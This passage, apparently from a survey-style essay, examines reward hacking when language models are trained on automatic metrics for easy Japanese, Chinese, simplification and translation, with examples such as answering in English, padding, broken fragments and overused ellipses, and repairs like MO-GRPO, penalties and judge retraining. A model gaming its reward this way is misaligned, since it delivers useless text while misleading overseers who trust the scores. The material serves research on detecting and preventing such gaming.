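| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.69 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
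| Llama, Chinese | −2.44 to −2.55 (TRank) | 0.69 to 0.71 | 33.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen, Chinese | −2.73 to −2.85 (TRank) | 0.73 to 0.73 | 53.9% | 68.1% |

GRPO had raised Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%, but with MO-GRPO the share fell to 5.6%. BLEURT did not fall in any of the five cases. Readability rose only slightly, except with Sarashina, so MO-GRPO mostly prevented gaming but did little to make the translations easier to read.

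Training hardly changed Qwen's two scores in Japanese, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. Either training improved something that neither score measures, or the judge responded to something other than quality. Ichihara and colleagues had no human judges to settle this, which they list as a limitation.

### When standardised scores cancel out

Giving two scores equal influence doesn't guarantee that the better output gets a higher advantage. Suppose seven of the eight outputs for a passage are the Japanese translation and the eighth is the English reply. GRPO gives the English reply an advantage of +2.65 and each translation −0.38. Under MO-GRPO, the English reply gets +2.65 for readability and −2.65 for BLEURT, which add up to zero. Each translation gets −0.38 and +0.38, which also add up to zero, so the model learns nothing from this group.

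The cancellation does not depend on the size of the differences. If the English reply's BLEURT score had been 0.10 instead of 0.57, its standardised score would still be −2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the difference when a group has one exception. Standardising stops readability from dominating, but it also removes any information about how low the exception's BLEURT score was.

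Now suppose that three of the seven Japanese versions are poor and also score 0.57 on BLEURT, while all seven still score 0.40 for readability. Half the group has the lower BLEURT score, so the standardised BLEURT scores are −1 and +1:

| Output | Readability, standardised | BLEURT, standardised | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reply (one) | +2.65 | −1.00 | +1.65 |
| Good Japanese translation (four) | −0.38 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
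| Poor Japanese translation (three) | −0.38 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

MO-GRPO would reinforce the English reply most. The poor translations make its BLEURT score look ordinary, while its readability score remains exceptional.

With only two outputs per group, each standardised score is +1 for one output and −1 for the other, unless the outputs tie. The two scores cancel whenever they disagree, so the model learns only from pairs in which one output is better on both. Ichihara and colleagues trained Sarashina this way and got 0.68 on BLEURT and 0.75 for readability, almost as good as the 0.69 and 0.76 it got with six outputs. With GRPO, larger groups made the gaming worse. Going from two outputs to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64.

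Rewards that cancel out can also leave a model mostly unchanged. In a test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward that tends to favour long answers with a score for matching the reference's length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which they regard as the right outcome for two conflicting goals. Llama-3-8B's Japanese readability score was suspiciously high before training, possibly because the model was answering in English, and it stayed at 0.89 after MO-GRPO. Its BLEURT score rose from 0.59 to 0.62, but if the model was answering in English before training, many of its answers probably stayed in English.

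### Other ways of balancing the scores

Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardising each score with a fixed average and standard deviation, estimated once on older test data. This prevented gaming too, with slightly worse results than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. Fixed calibration preserves the size of differences, but it becomes inaccurate when the type of text changes. Llama's Japanese readability scores averaged 0.428 on news and 0.737 on social media posts, so a calibration made on one would be wrong for the other.

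Ichihara and Jinnai (2025), in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, change the weights during training instead. Their method, AW-GRPO, fits a straight line to each score's recent values and uses its slope:

New weight = old weight × e^(−η × slope)

The constant η controls how fast the weights change, and the method then rescales them to add up to 1. It lowers the weight of a score that climbs quickly and raises the weight of one that falls. In three training runs with Sarashina, the weights averaged 0.69 for BLEURT and 0.31 for jReadability. BLEURT was 0.66 both before and after training, compared with 0.63 after GRPO. Readability rose from 0.70 to 0.80. GPT-4o-mini picked AW-GRPO's translations over GRPO's in 74.5% of comparisons.

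AW-GRPO can limit a failure that nobody has foreseen, because it only has to detect that one score is rising unusually fast. In an advertising task, the model had to write five different texts per prompt, and one reward measured how different they were. The model trained with plain GRPO wrote fewer than five for all 500 test prompts, apparently because the diversity score was an average over however many texts it wrote. The model trained with AW-GRPO did this for about four prompts. But the method can't distinguish gaming from real progress, so it also holds back a score that rises quickly because the texts are getting better.

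*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does, and then standardises the sums over the whole training batch. Unlike MO-GRPO, it was designed to distinguish cases that GRPO treats alike. For example, GRPO gives two outputs with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two outputs with 0 and 2, although the second case may mean that one output met two requirements instead of one. The paper tests GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, so its results don't show how the method handles readability or similarity scores.

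In mathematics, they gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). With both GRPO and GDPO, models first maximised the length reward, which was easier, while correctness dropped. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

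For easy Japanese, the equivalent rule would count an output's readability only if its BLEURT score is above a minimum. The table applies this rule and the earlier ones to Llama's two outputs. The fixed calibration uses the literary spreads given earlier.

| Rule | English reply | Japanese translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.56 | 1.09 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Sum with AW-GRPO's average weights | 0.70 | 0.60 |
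| Sum after dividing by fixed standard deviations | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| Sum after standardising within the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, with readability counted only if BLEURT is at least 0.65 | 0.57 | 1.09 |

Only the last rule selects the translation. Fixed weights could also select it, but only if BLEURT had more than 83% of the total weight. Untrained Llama averaged 0.65 on BLEURT, so with the minimum, many genuine translations would get no credit for readability. The rule also depends on BLEURT as the mathematics experiment depended on a check against the known answer, but BLEURT-20 gave a German hotel review more than 0.8 against unrelated references.

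Two later methods deal with outputs that score high on some measures and low on others. *GD²PO* (2026) ignores an output if some of its standardised scores are positive and others negative, and gives less weight to prompts where few outputs remain. In the group with three poor translations, this would remove the English reply, but also the four good translations, because their readability is slightly below average. Only the poor translations would remain, and training would make them less likely. *GPDPO* (2026) argues that such filtering can discard useful signals and depends on what else is in the group. It uses Pareto dominance, under which one output beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Each good translation then beats each poor one, as it should, but the English reply also beats each poor translation.

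### Penalties for known failures

A more direct repair is to change the reward so that a known trick no longer raises it. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese, they also tried assigning a TRank score of 10 (extremely hard text) to any output that langdetect did not recognise as Chinese. With this penalty, the share of non-Chinese outputs under GRPO fell from 68.7% to 1.2%, and the win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO with the penalty reached 0.6% and 74.0%. The penalty alone thus raised GRPO's win rate about as much as MO-GRPO's standardising alone did (to 71.7%), and combining the two added little.

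The penalty depends on the language detector. The test set has 997 passages, but langdetect recognised only 851 of the human reference translations as Chinese. The shares of non-Chinese output are measured against those 851. If langdetect does equally badly in training, about one correct translation in seven would also get the penalty. The detector may also miss mixed text, which is why WALAR, by Liu and colleagues, needed a second program in addition to its language check.

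Ichihara and Jinnai give an example of an output that a language check would probably pass. For the headline "Adapt the old, accommodate the new to solve issue", the model trained with GRPO produced a good Japanese sentence followed by a garbled transcription of it in Latin letters. The transcription raised readability from 0.74 to 1.0 and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72, so the plain sum was higher with the transcription than without it. Even with AW-GRPO's average weights, the output with the transcription would score slightly higher, 0.807 to 0.802, although the model trained with AW-GRPO wrote the sentence without it.

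*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026) reports that its model, IberianLLM, often kept writing until it reached the maximum length. SARI, the main reward, often gave these outputs higher scores than the same outputs cut off at the right place. The extra text lowered SARI's deletion component, but it also made the output more likely to contain words that the reference had added or kept.

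They combined SARI, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two penalties:

Reward = (SARI − copying penalty) × length factor

The copying penalty is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source and the reference is not. A negative difference counts as zero. The length factor is 1 as long as the output has at most five words more than the reference. Beyond that it is:

Length factor = e^(−4 × extra words / words in the reference)

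Under the length penalty, if the reference has 20 words, a 25-word output keeps its full reward, a 26-word output keeps 30%, and a 40-word output keeps less than 2%. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the padding. The evidence for better simplification is weaker, because SARI was both the reward and the test. The model trained on English examples raised its SARI score from 43.31 to 44.50 out of 100 on expert-written Catalan simplifications, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.18 to 2.20. Models trained on machine-translated Catalan or Spanish examples showed no significant change. The penalties cover only the two faults that Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues anticipated. A model can avoid the copying penalty by changing one word of the source, and the length factor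 doesn't penalise outputs that are too short.

*RLDE* (2026) guards against the opposite trick, deleting text to make it more readable. It trains a model to improve a document in a series of edits. The reward weights Flesch Reading Ease at 0.40, how predictable the text is for a language model at 0.35, and grammar at 0.25. It subtracts points if an edit shortens the text or changes its meaning too much. Because each edit is compared only with the previous version, small cuts can add up without a penalty. If each edit had to keep at least 90% of the previous length, ten edits could still shrink a document to about 35% of its original length.

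Penalties like these work well once somebody has read enough outputs to know what to forbid. Balancing the scores does not remove the need for them. Jinnai used MO-GRPO for the Japanese-English models described earlier and still needed the separate penalties for format and length.

### Keep it Simple: multiplying the scores

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs without simplified examples to imitate. They scored simplicity, fluency and preserved content from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores, because a product falls sharply when any one score is low. In a sum, high scores on the other two can make up for a zero.

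Multiplying helps only if a failure brings some score close to zero. BLEURT gave the English reply 0.57, so its product in the earlier table is still twice that of the alternative. *Keep it Simple* therefore also has two guardrails, checks that set the whole reward to zero. The first applies if the output is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original, and the second if it contains the name of a person, place or organisation that is not in the original. These block heavy cutting, padding and some invented facts, but they are as specific as the Catalan penalties. The second also sets the reward to zero for a harmless change from "La Paz" to "Bolivia".

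Another safeguard limits how much a model can gain from simplicity. The score for easier words is highest when the words the model adds are more common than those it removes by 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, the median in professional simplifications. The score falls to zero at twice that amount and stays there. With a similar target of 0.7 for jReadability, the English reply at 0.99 and the translation at 0.40 would be almost equally far off, so the translation would win because of its higher BLEURT score. With a target of 0.8, the English reply would be closer by 0.21 and would again have the higher total if the two scores were added.

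To see what each part contributed, Laban and colleagues trained further versions with one part missing. Without the fluency score, the model wrote short phrases with excessive punctuation, such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.." Yet this version beat the complete model on almost every automatic measure:

| Reward | SARI | BLEU | Easier than the original, according to Lexile | Content preserved |
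|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.636 |
| Without fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 0.901 |

The broken text still scored as easier on Lexile, a commercial readability score that was not used in training. Laban and colleagues explain that the model had learned to string together high-scoring phrases. Anyone choosing between the two versions of the model by these scores would have picked the one that could not write sentences.

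Part of the fluency score works without a list of known faults. Laban and colleagues expected the model to find weaknesses in a fixed fluency score, for example by changing capital letters. They added a second network that learns to tell the model's outputs from real news paragraphs, and they retrained it after every 2,000 examples. If the model adopts a new trick, the network can learn to recognise it from the latest outputs. A similar network trained on real Japanese text would probably have detected Llama's English within one round. However, it recognises only text that looks unusual, so it would miss a wrong number in a fluent paragraph.

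Crowd workers took an average of 143 seconds to answer questions about news articles with the complete model's simplified versions, compared with 174 seconds with the originals. Part of the gain came from the shorter text. After adjusting for length, workers were 6% faster than expected with the model's versions and 15% faster with versions by professional editors.

### Re-RIGHT: counting unknown words as hard

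The other repairs leave the readability score as it is and limit the damage. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, use a score that treats unfamiliar material in the opposite way to jReadability. Their method, Re-RIGHT, simplifies texts for learners of English, Japanese, Korean or Chinese, using lists that assign 43,786 words to the levels of standard language exams:

Vocabulary coverage = content words at or below the learner's level / all content words

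Any word that is not on the list counts as too hard, including misspellings and invented words. An English word in a Japanese text therefore lowers the score, whereas in jReadability it avoids a deduction. Nobody has to foresee which language a model might switch to, but someone must compile a list for each language, and the score also marks down easy words that are missing from it.

Re-RIGHT adds two more rewards. A network checks whether each original sentence and its simplified version imply each other, and a larger language model rates how natural the text is. The table shows average scores out of 100 across the four languages for a four-billion-parameter model trained with all three rewards or with one left out.

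| Training | Vocabulary coverage | Meaning preserved | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without the meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the naturalness reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Vocabulary coverage is highest where the text is worst, so the vocabulary score has to be combined with the other two. Even with all three rewards, the model sometimes failed. For example, it described the astronaut Judith Resnik, an engineer and pilot, as a person who "worked in electricity, software, medicine, flew planes". All three scores are also automatic, and Jeong and colleagues say that only longer tests with learners could show whether the texts are useful.

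Re-RIGHT's score may still have a loophole for foreign words. Before counting, a program removes proper nouns and words it labels "X", a category that often includes foreign words. If it labels English words in a Japanese text either way, they are left out of the calculation instead of counting as unknown. An output with twenty English words and five easy Japanese ones would then have a vocabulary coverage of 100%, and only the other two rewards would keep the model writing in Japanese.

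## What gaming shows about the validity of a score

Most of these repairs came after someone read the outputs and saw what was wrong. A team that looks only at scores has to decide what it can conclude from them, which is a question of validity. Validity is a property of a conclusion, so the same metric can support one conclusion but not another. For example, a jReadability score of 5.8 for a textbook passage is good evidence that beginners can read it, but the same formula gave an English flood notice 11.28, which is no evidence about learners of Japanese.

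*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that social scientists commonly state what they want to measure, which observations they will use, and how they would defend the link between the two. Researchers who evaluate generated text often skip this step. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), which analyzes papers from 2020 to 2025, finds that researchers choose their metric largely independently of the quality they report on, and default to common options for both.

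### Three faults behind a misleading score

The score may never have measured the goal. *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2021) compared SARI with "simplicity gain", the number of successful rewordings that people count in a simplified sentence. In one sentence, a system made three good replacements, such as "main" for "principal". People gave it an average gain of 1.83, and its SARI score was 0.462. Another sentence had only one good replacement and a gain of 1.25, but it scored higher on SARI, at 0.587, because SARI also gives credit for words that a system rightly leaves alone. These examples are hand-picked, but over all 372 sentences SARI's correlation with simplicity gain was only 0.331, and every other metric did worse.

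A score can also measure the goal, but only for ordinary text. Sentence length is a fair guide to the difficulty of texts that people write, but not of texts in which a program has inserted full stops at random.

Finally, each score may accurately measure its intended quality while the task has a requirement that nobody scored. For example, a city might ask for a notice in Japanese but score only its readability and meaning, not its language.

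Imagining a perfect judge of the quality the metric is meant to measure helps tell these faults apart. If the judge would also score the bad text high, the evaluation is missing a condition. If not, the metric is wrong about that text, and the next step is to check whether it is also wrong about ordinary text.

Llama's English reply to a request for easy Japanese is hard to score. A perfect judge of meaning would score it fairly high, since it is a reasonable paraphrase. The reply is also easy for anyone who knows English, so jReadability's 0.99 is about right if readability means plain wording. That is only luck, because the formula would give much the same score to an equally short sentence from an English insurance contract. The score is wrong if readability means ease for a Japanese reader, since the reply is useless to a Japanese child who knows no English. The experiments in Chinese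 suggest that the main problem was the lack of a language check, because adding one removed nearly all the wrong-language outputs even though the metrics themselves were not improved.

The German hotel review that scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" is easier to classify. The fault is in the metric, since a perfect judge of meaning would give the review almost no credit. BLEURT's scores are consistent with human judgments of ordinary translations, but they are wrong outside that normal range. Checking the language would not catch the problem, because the request was for German.

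The right fix depends on why the score failed. If the score omits a condition of the task, another check is needed. If the outputs fall outside the range where the metric works, the fix is to limit the outputs or use a better metric. Training more carefully on a score won't help if it never measured the goal.

### Why a raised score is not enough

Researchers usually defend a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Gaming limits what that evidence can establish:

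1. Researchers accept a metric because it agrees with human ratings of ordinary outputs.
2. Training or selection by the metric changes the outputs.
3. Agreement on the ordinary outputs does not establish agreement on the changed ones.

A higher score alone is not evidence that the text is better. The text may well be better, but to find out, someone has to check the new outputs themselves or check whether the metric is valid for them.

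*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this reasoning into a definition, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since adopted. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the goal on the behaviour of some initial model. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the initial model did. In one example, a traffic simulation includes a few self-driving cars. With ordinary drivers, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but left the cars behind them stuck.

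### Agreement depends on what people rated

Metrics' initial agreement with human ratings is less reliable than a single correlation suggests. Alva-Manchego and colleagues had 15 crowd workers rate each of 600 simplified sentences from six systems on whether it was easier to understand than the original. They then calculated each metric's correlation with the ratings, for all sentences and for the lower-rated and higher-rated halves separately.

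| Metric | All 600 | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision version) | 0.617 | 0.512 | 0.287 |
| BLEU | 0.496 | 0.405 | 0.235 |
| SARI | 0.359 | 0.336 | 0.139 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.117 | 0.272 | 0.093 |

Correlations tend to shrink when the range of quality is narrower. That would affect both halves, but here the correlations are much weaker among the better sentences. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good sign that a simplification is bad, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean it is good. They recommend human evaluation for any final claim that one system is better than another. Training on these metrics is a problem because it pushes outputs towards high scores, where the metrics are least informative.

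The pattern isn't universal. In an older set of 1,750 ratings that asked only about sentence structure, BLEU agreed better with people in the higher-rated half (0.643) than in the lower one (0.421). The type of system mattered even more. BLEU's correlation was 0.661 for neural systems and 0.130 for systems that split sentences by hand-written rules. Earlier researchers used the same data to argue that BLEU measures structural simplicity poorly, but for their sentence-level test they picked the kinds of systems on which BLEU does badly.

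Newer metrics have the same problem. In *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation*, Maddela and Alva-Manchego (2025) tested metrics on paragraphs and whole documents. On Wikipedia paragraphs, BLEU had a respectable correlation of 0.432 with ratings of simplicity. On medical abstracts, where judges chose the more readable of two versions, BLEU's result works out to 49 matches with the judges' choices out of 120, slightly below chance. LENS, a metric trained on human ratings of simplified sentences, matched 83. But its correlation with ratings of preserved meaning on the Wikipedia paragraphs was slightly negative, at −0.114.

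Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, found similar shifts in translation. They damaged the outputs of many systems, for example by dropping or swapping words, and counted how often each metric gave the damaged version a lower score. The metrics' accuracy and ranking both changed from one system to the next. Accuracy was lowest for poor translations, the reverse of the pattern in the 600 simplified sentences. The method may partly explain this difference, since dropping a word from an already bad translation doesn't always make it worse, and no people rated the damaged versions.

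*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) argues that reported correlations are usually not robust enough to justify using a metric for general purposes. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models scored whole systems well, but older reference-based metrics did better on single passages. GRPO compares several versions of the same passage, so a metric that ranks systems well may still be a poor reward.

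### Three causes of undeserved rewards

Pang and colleagues show how outputs change when a scorer is used as the reward. In one experiment, they planted 500 labelling errors in the training data for a Sudoku judge, which led a generator to end most of its grids in 7. This illustrates how human labelling mistakes can cause undeserved rewards. They describe two other causes and designed a Sudoku experiment for each.

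One of these causes is a coincidence in the data. Pang and colleagues trained a judge on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, a digit was repeated among the last nine, so the judge could do well by checking only those digits.

The remaining cause is a gap in the training data, which in this experiment contained only grids ending in 1. The judge accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings.

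| Cause | Judge's accuracy on test grids | Valid grids while training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Coincidence | 99.9% | 6.6% (first 1,500 steps) |
| Gap | 96.5% | under 10% |

The judge's accuracy does not predict which generator will do best. In the experiment with the most accurate judge, the generator quickly learned not to repeat digits at the end, and its invalid grids without such repeats earned an average reward of 0.983 out of 1.

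Real text gave similar results. Professional translators had marked the errors in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a network to predict whether each word was free of errors. The translators had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."). When Pang and colleagues used the network's predictions as the reward for training a translation model, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only by imitation.

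In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", and in yet another, the phrase "in accordance with". In the "conduct" run, a sentence about countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission came out saying that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". Pang and colleagues suspect that if they had banned these words, the model would have overused others that are harder to notice.

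Pang and colleagues' summarisation experiment shows that a gap in the data can look much like a missing condition. The task was to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and the reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate. Its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens. Pang and colleagues count this as a gap in the data, but they concede that a nearly empty summary is technically faithful. Even a perfect judge of faithfulness would have accepted many of these summaries, and the reward didn't measure whether a summary was informative.

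They also trained a German-to-English model on a small version of BLEURT. The model's BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens became more and more repetitive. Among these long translations, those in which more than 40% of the three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. This may be because only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations in BLEURT's training data had more than 40% repeats.

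Yan et al. and Shu et al. found that training on BLEURT left translations into English intact, but a fault that appears only in very long sentences could easily go unnoticed in an average over a whole test set.

These experiments show that gaming can happen with reasonable settings, but the models were small, and Pang and colleagues did not study how easily it happens in practice. Gaming also doesn't always destroy the correlation between a score and the goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation in four simulated environments, none of which involved text. It was lower after training than early on, but still high in most cases where gaming had occurred. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so it doesn't change if training adds the same ten undeserved points to every output.

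### How much optimisation a correlation can bear

Light optimisation may keep outputs close enough to ordinary text for the metric to remain valid. In the experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's readability score rose slightly and its BLEURT score did not fall.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem that makes "close enough" more precise. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal on the initial model's outputs, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the old ones. D is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when outputs that used to be rare become common. With all gains measured in standard deviations of the initial outputs:

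Gain in the goal ≥ (gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Take the city that has its model write eight versions of each flood notice and publishes the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores follow the bell curve and all notices are equally hard to write. Choosing the best of eight then raises the average score by 1.42 standard deviations, and D is 3.27. The guarantee depends on the correlation:

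| Correlation between score and goal | Guaranteed change in the goal |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | at least +0.71 |
| 0.617 (BERTScore, all 600 simplifications) | at least 0.00 |
| 0.287 (BERTScore, higher-rated half) | no worse than −1.07 |

These are worst cases, and the real result will usually be better. But BERTScore's correlation of 0.617 across all 600 simplified sentences is barely high enough to rule out harm from choosing among eight versions. Training can change the output much more than that. If it makes the model always write a notice that it used to produce once in ten thousand outputs, D is 9,999. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the term subtracted from the proxy's gain is about 44 standard deviations, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

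Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chat model on a small reward model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the goal. Before this training, the chat model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. It scored 9.16 after training with no limit on how far it could drift from its starting point, and 16.94 with the best penalty for drifting. Light optimisation therefore helped slightly, but the larger reward model is itself an automatic score. The researchers did not train on it directly for comparison because they found that a model could game it too.

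A penalty for drifting isn't always enough. The ellipses spread through Pang and colleagues' translations despite a penalty with a weight a hundred times that in a well-known study of training chat assistants, although such weights are hard to compare when the rewards differ. Most metrics probably have a safe range, but finding its limit takes some measurement of the goal, which the score was supposed to replace.

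### Translations that people preferred

Another objection is that people sometimes like the outputs of metric-trained models. In the study by Shu and colleagues, judges found translations from a model trained on BLEURT about as good as those from the original model. Stronger evidence comes from Google's TranslateGemma translation models. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes training them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on five rewards, including MetricX-24 and a measure of character overlap with a reference.

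Professional translators then marked the errors made by the largest TranslateGemma model and by Gemma 3, the model it started from, in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma did better in seven. From English to Marathi, for example, it had 3.1 error points, compared with 4.7 for Gemma 3. The two models were roughly level in the two pairs with German as the target. From Japanese to English, TranslateGemma did worse, with 13.4 error points compared with 11.6, because it mistranslated more names.

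These results show that training on metrics doesn't always harm text, and the argument doesn't assume that it does. We know from translators' checks that TranslateGemma improved. MetricX-24 alone would have been a less reliable guide. From English to German, its error score fell 27% on another test set, from 1.63 to 1.19, while the translators gave 2.3 error points to TranslateGemma and 2.2 to Gemma 3. The report also doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and the imitation stage, so some or all of the improvement may have come from better examples.

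### Faults made by hand

Some of the evidence against metrics comes from texts that researchers damaged on purpose, which real systems may never produce. These tests show that a metric can overrate a text, but not that any published score is too high.

Still, some faults that researchers first introduced by hand have also appeared in the output of trained models. The full stops that Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted at random look artificial, but the simplification model that Laban and colleagues trained without a fluency score broke up its sentences in much the same way. In tests by He and colleagues, adding more copies of a translation's last words hardly changed its BLEURT score, and the model that Pang and colleagues trained on BLEURT became repetitive.

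Tests made by hand therefore help show what to look for. Maddela and Alva-Manchego deleted the longest fifth of the sentences in good simplifications, and REFEREE, a learned metric that uses no reference, detected the loss in only 10.7% of cases. Anyone who trains a model on REFEREE should check whether the model has started leaving out content. But passing such tests is only weak reassurance about a metric, as the hotel review showed for BLEURT.

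### Retraining the judge

If a metric fails on new outputs, its developers can train it on those outputs. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Chinese video subtitles. They trained a judge to tell GPT-4o's English translations from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it was right 99.5% of the time. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to raise the judge's score. The reward kept rising, but the model began to translate text that wasn't in the subtitles. According to GPT-4o's ratings, its translations improved at first and then got worse. The judge had learned to recognise the untrained model's mistakes, not the different ones that the trained model was making.

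RIVAL alternates between training the model and training the judge. After each round, the model translates the subtitles again, and the judge learns to distinguish these new translations from GPT-4o's. The table shows the results on subtitles.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, rated by GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.89 |
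| With the original judge | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| After retraining the judge once | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| After retraining it twice | 3.06 | 66.49 |

Retraining the judge once improved the model more than imitation did. After a second retraining, the model's rating from GPT-4o fell, while its CometKiwi score rose slightly. Li and colleagues think that a judge trained only to pick the better of two translations leaves the model too much freedom, so they also trained the judge to predict BLEU. BLEU on general English-to-Chinese texts then rose in each round, from 34.76 to 38.62 to 39.39, whereas it fell from 33.34 to 30.14 without this addition.

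The improvement did not carry over to English-to-German translation, which was not part of the training. The same model's BLEU score on that task fell in every round, from 27.23 before training to 25.25 at the end. GPT-4o's ratings are also not independent, because GPT-4o wrote the translations that the judge learned to prefer.

RIVAL is the best answer to the argument so far, because it renews the metric's agreement on the model's current outputs. It also depends on the argument's premises, since a judge with 99.5% accuracy would not need retraining if that accuracy held for the new outputs. Each round of training makes another check necessary, and someone has to supply good translations for the comparison.

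### When a score is only reported

If nobody has used a metric to train a system or select its outputs, those outputs have not shifted in the metric's favour. The metric's past agreement with human ratings is then still evidence of its validity, provided that the systems being scored resemble the ones people rated. A model can learn to game BLEURT, but that is no reason to distrust BLEURT's ranking of three ordinary translation systems.

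A score can mislead even when nobody has optimised anything, either because it never measured the goal or because it leaves out a condition the text must meet. For example, Llama sometimes answered requests for Chinese in another language even before its readability training, and neither BLEURT nor TRank was designed to check the output language.

It can also be hard to know whether a metric influenced the outputs. To make training examples for TranslateGemma, Google had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each source text and kept the one that MetricX-24 scored best. Any model that imitates those examples learns some of the traits that MetricX-24 scores highly, even if its developers never use the metric in training. If they then use MetricX-24 to compare their model with a competitor's, the metric's errors may affect the two models differently. WMT used professional annotators for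 its official 2025 evaluation of translation systems (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

Human ratings of every output are expensive, but a small sample can correct the automatic scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of two systems. Suppose both systems translate 2,000 sentences, and people rate the translations of 100 of them, chosen at random. On the 1,900 unrated sentences, the metric puts system A three points ahead. On the 100 rated ones, it puts A four points ahead, while people put A only one point ahead. The metric therefore overstates A's lead by three points, and the corrected lead is zero:

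Corrected lead = metric's lead on unrated sentences + (human lead − metric's lead on rated sentences) = 3 + (1 − 4) = 0

The full method also multiplies the metric's scores by a weight that reduces their influence when they are uninformative. For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the metric is, because the rated sample measures the metric's error on the same systems.

A good metric reduces the number of human ratings needed to compare two systems. With many unrated sentences, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across sentences, between the systems' difference in metric score and their difference in human score. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. If one system has gamed the metric, the correlation may fall and the team may have to pay for more ratings, but the undeserved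 points no longer determine which system wins.

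## Checking a score against evidence that was not optimised

A held-out evaluator is a human or automatic judge whose verdicts played no part in training the systems or selecting their outputs. A sample of human ratings can correct a metric when the raters are held out in this way. Another metric can also serve as a held-out evaluator, but only if it doesn't share the faults of the metric it checks.

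### Degrees of independence

Suppose a team has trained a translation model on MetricX-24 and wants to know whether its translations improved. Scoring new texts with MetricX-24 shows only whether the higher scores carry over to them. If the model has learned to exploit a fault in the metric, that fault will inflate the new scores too.

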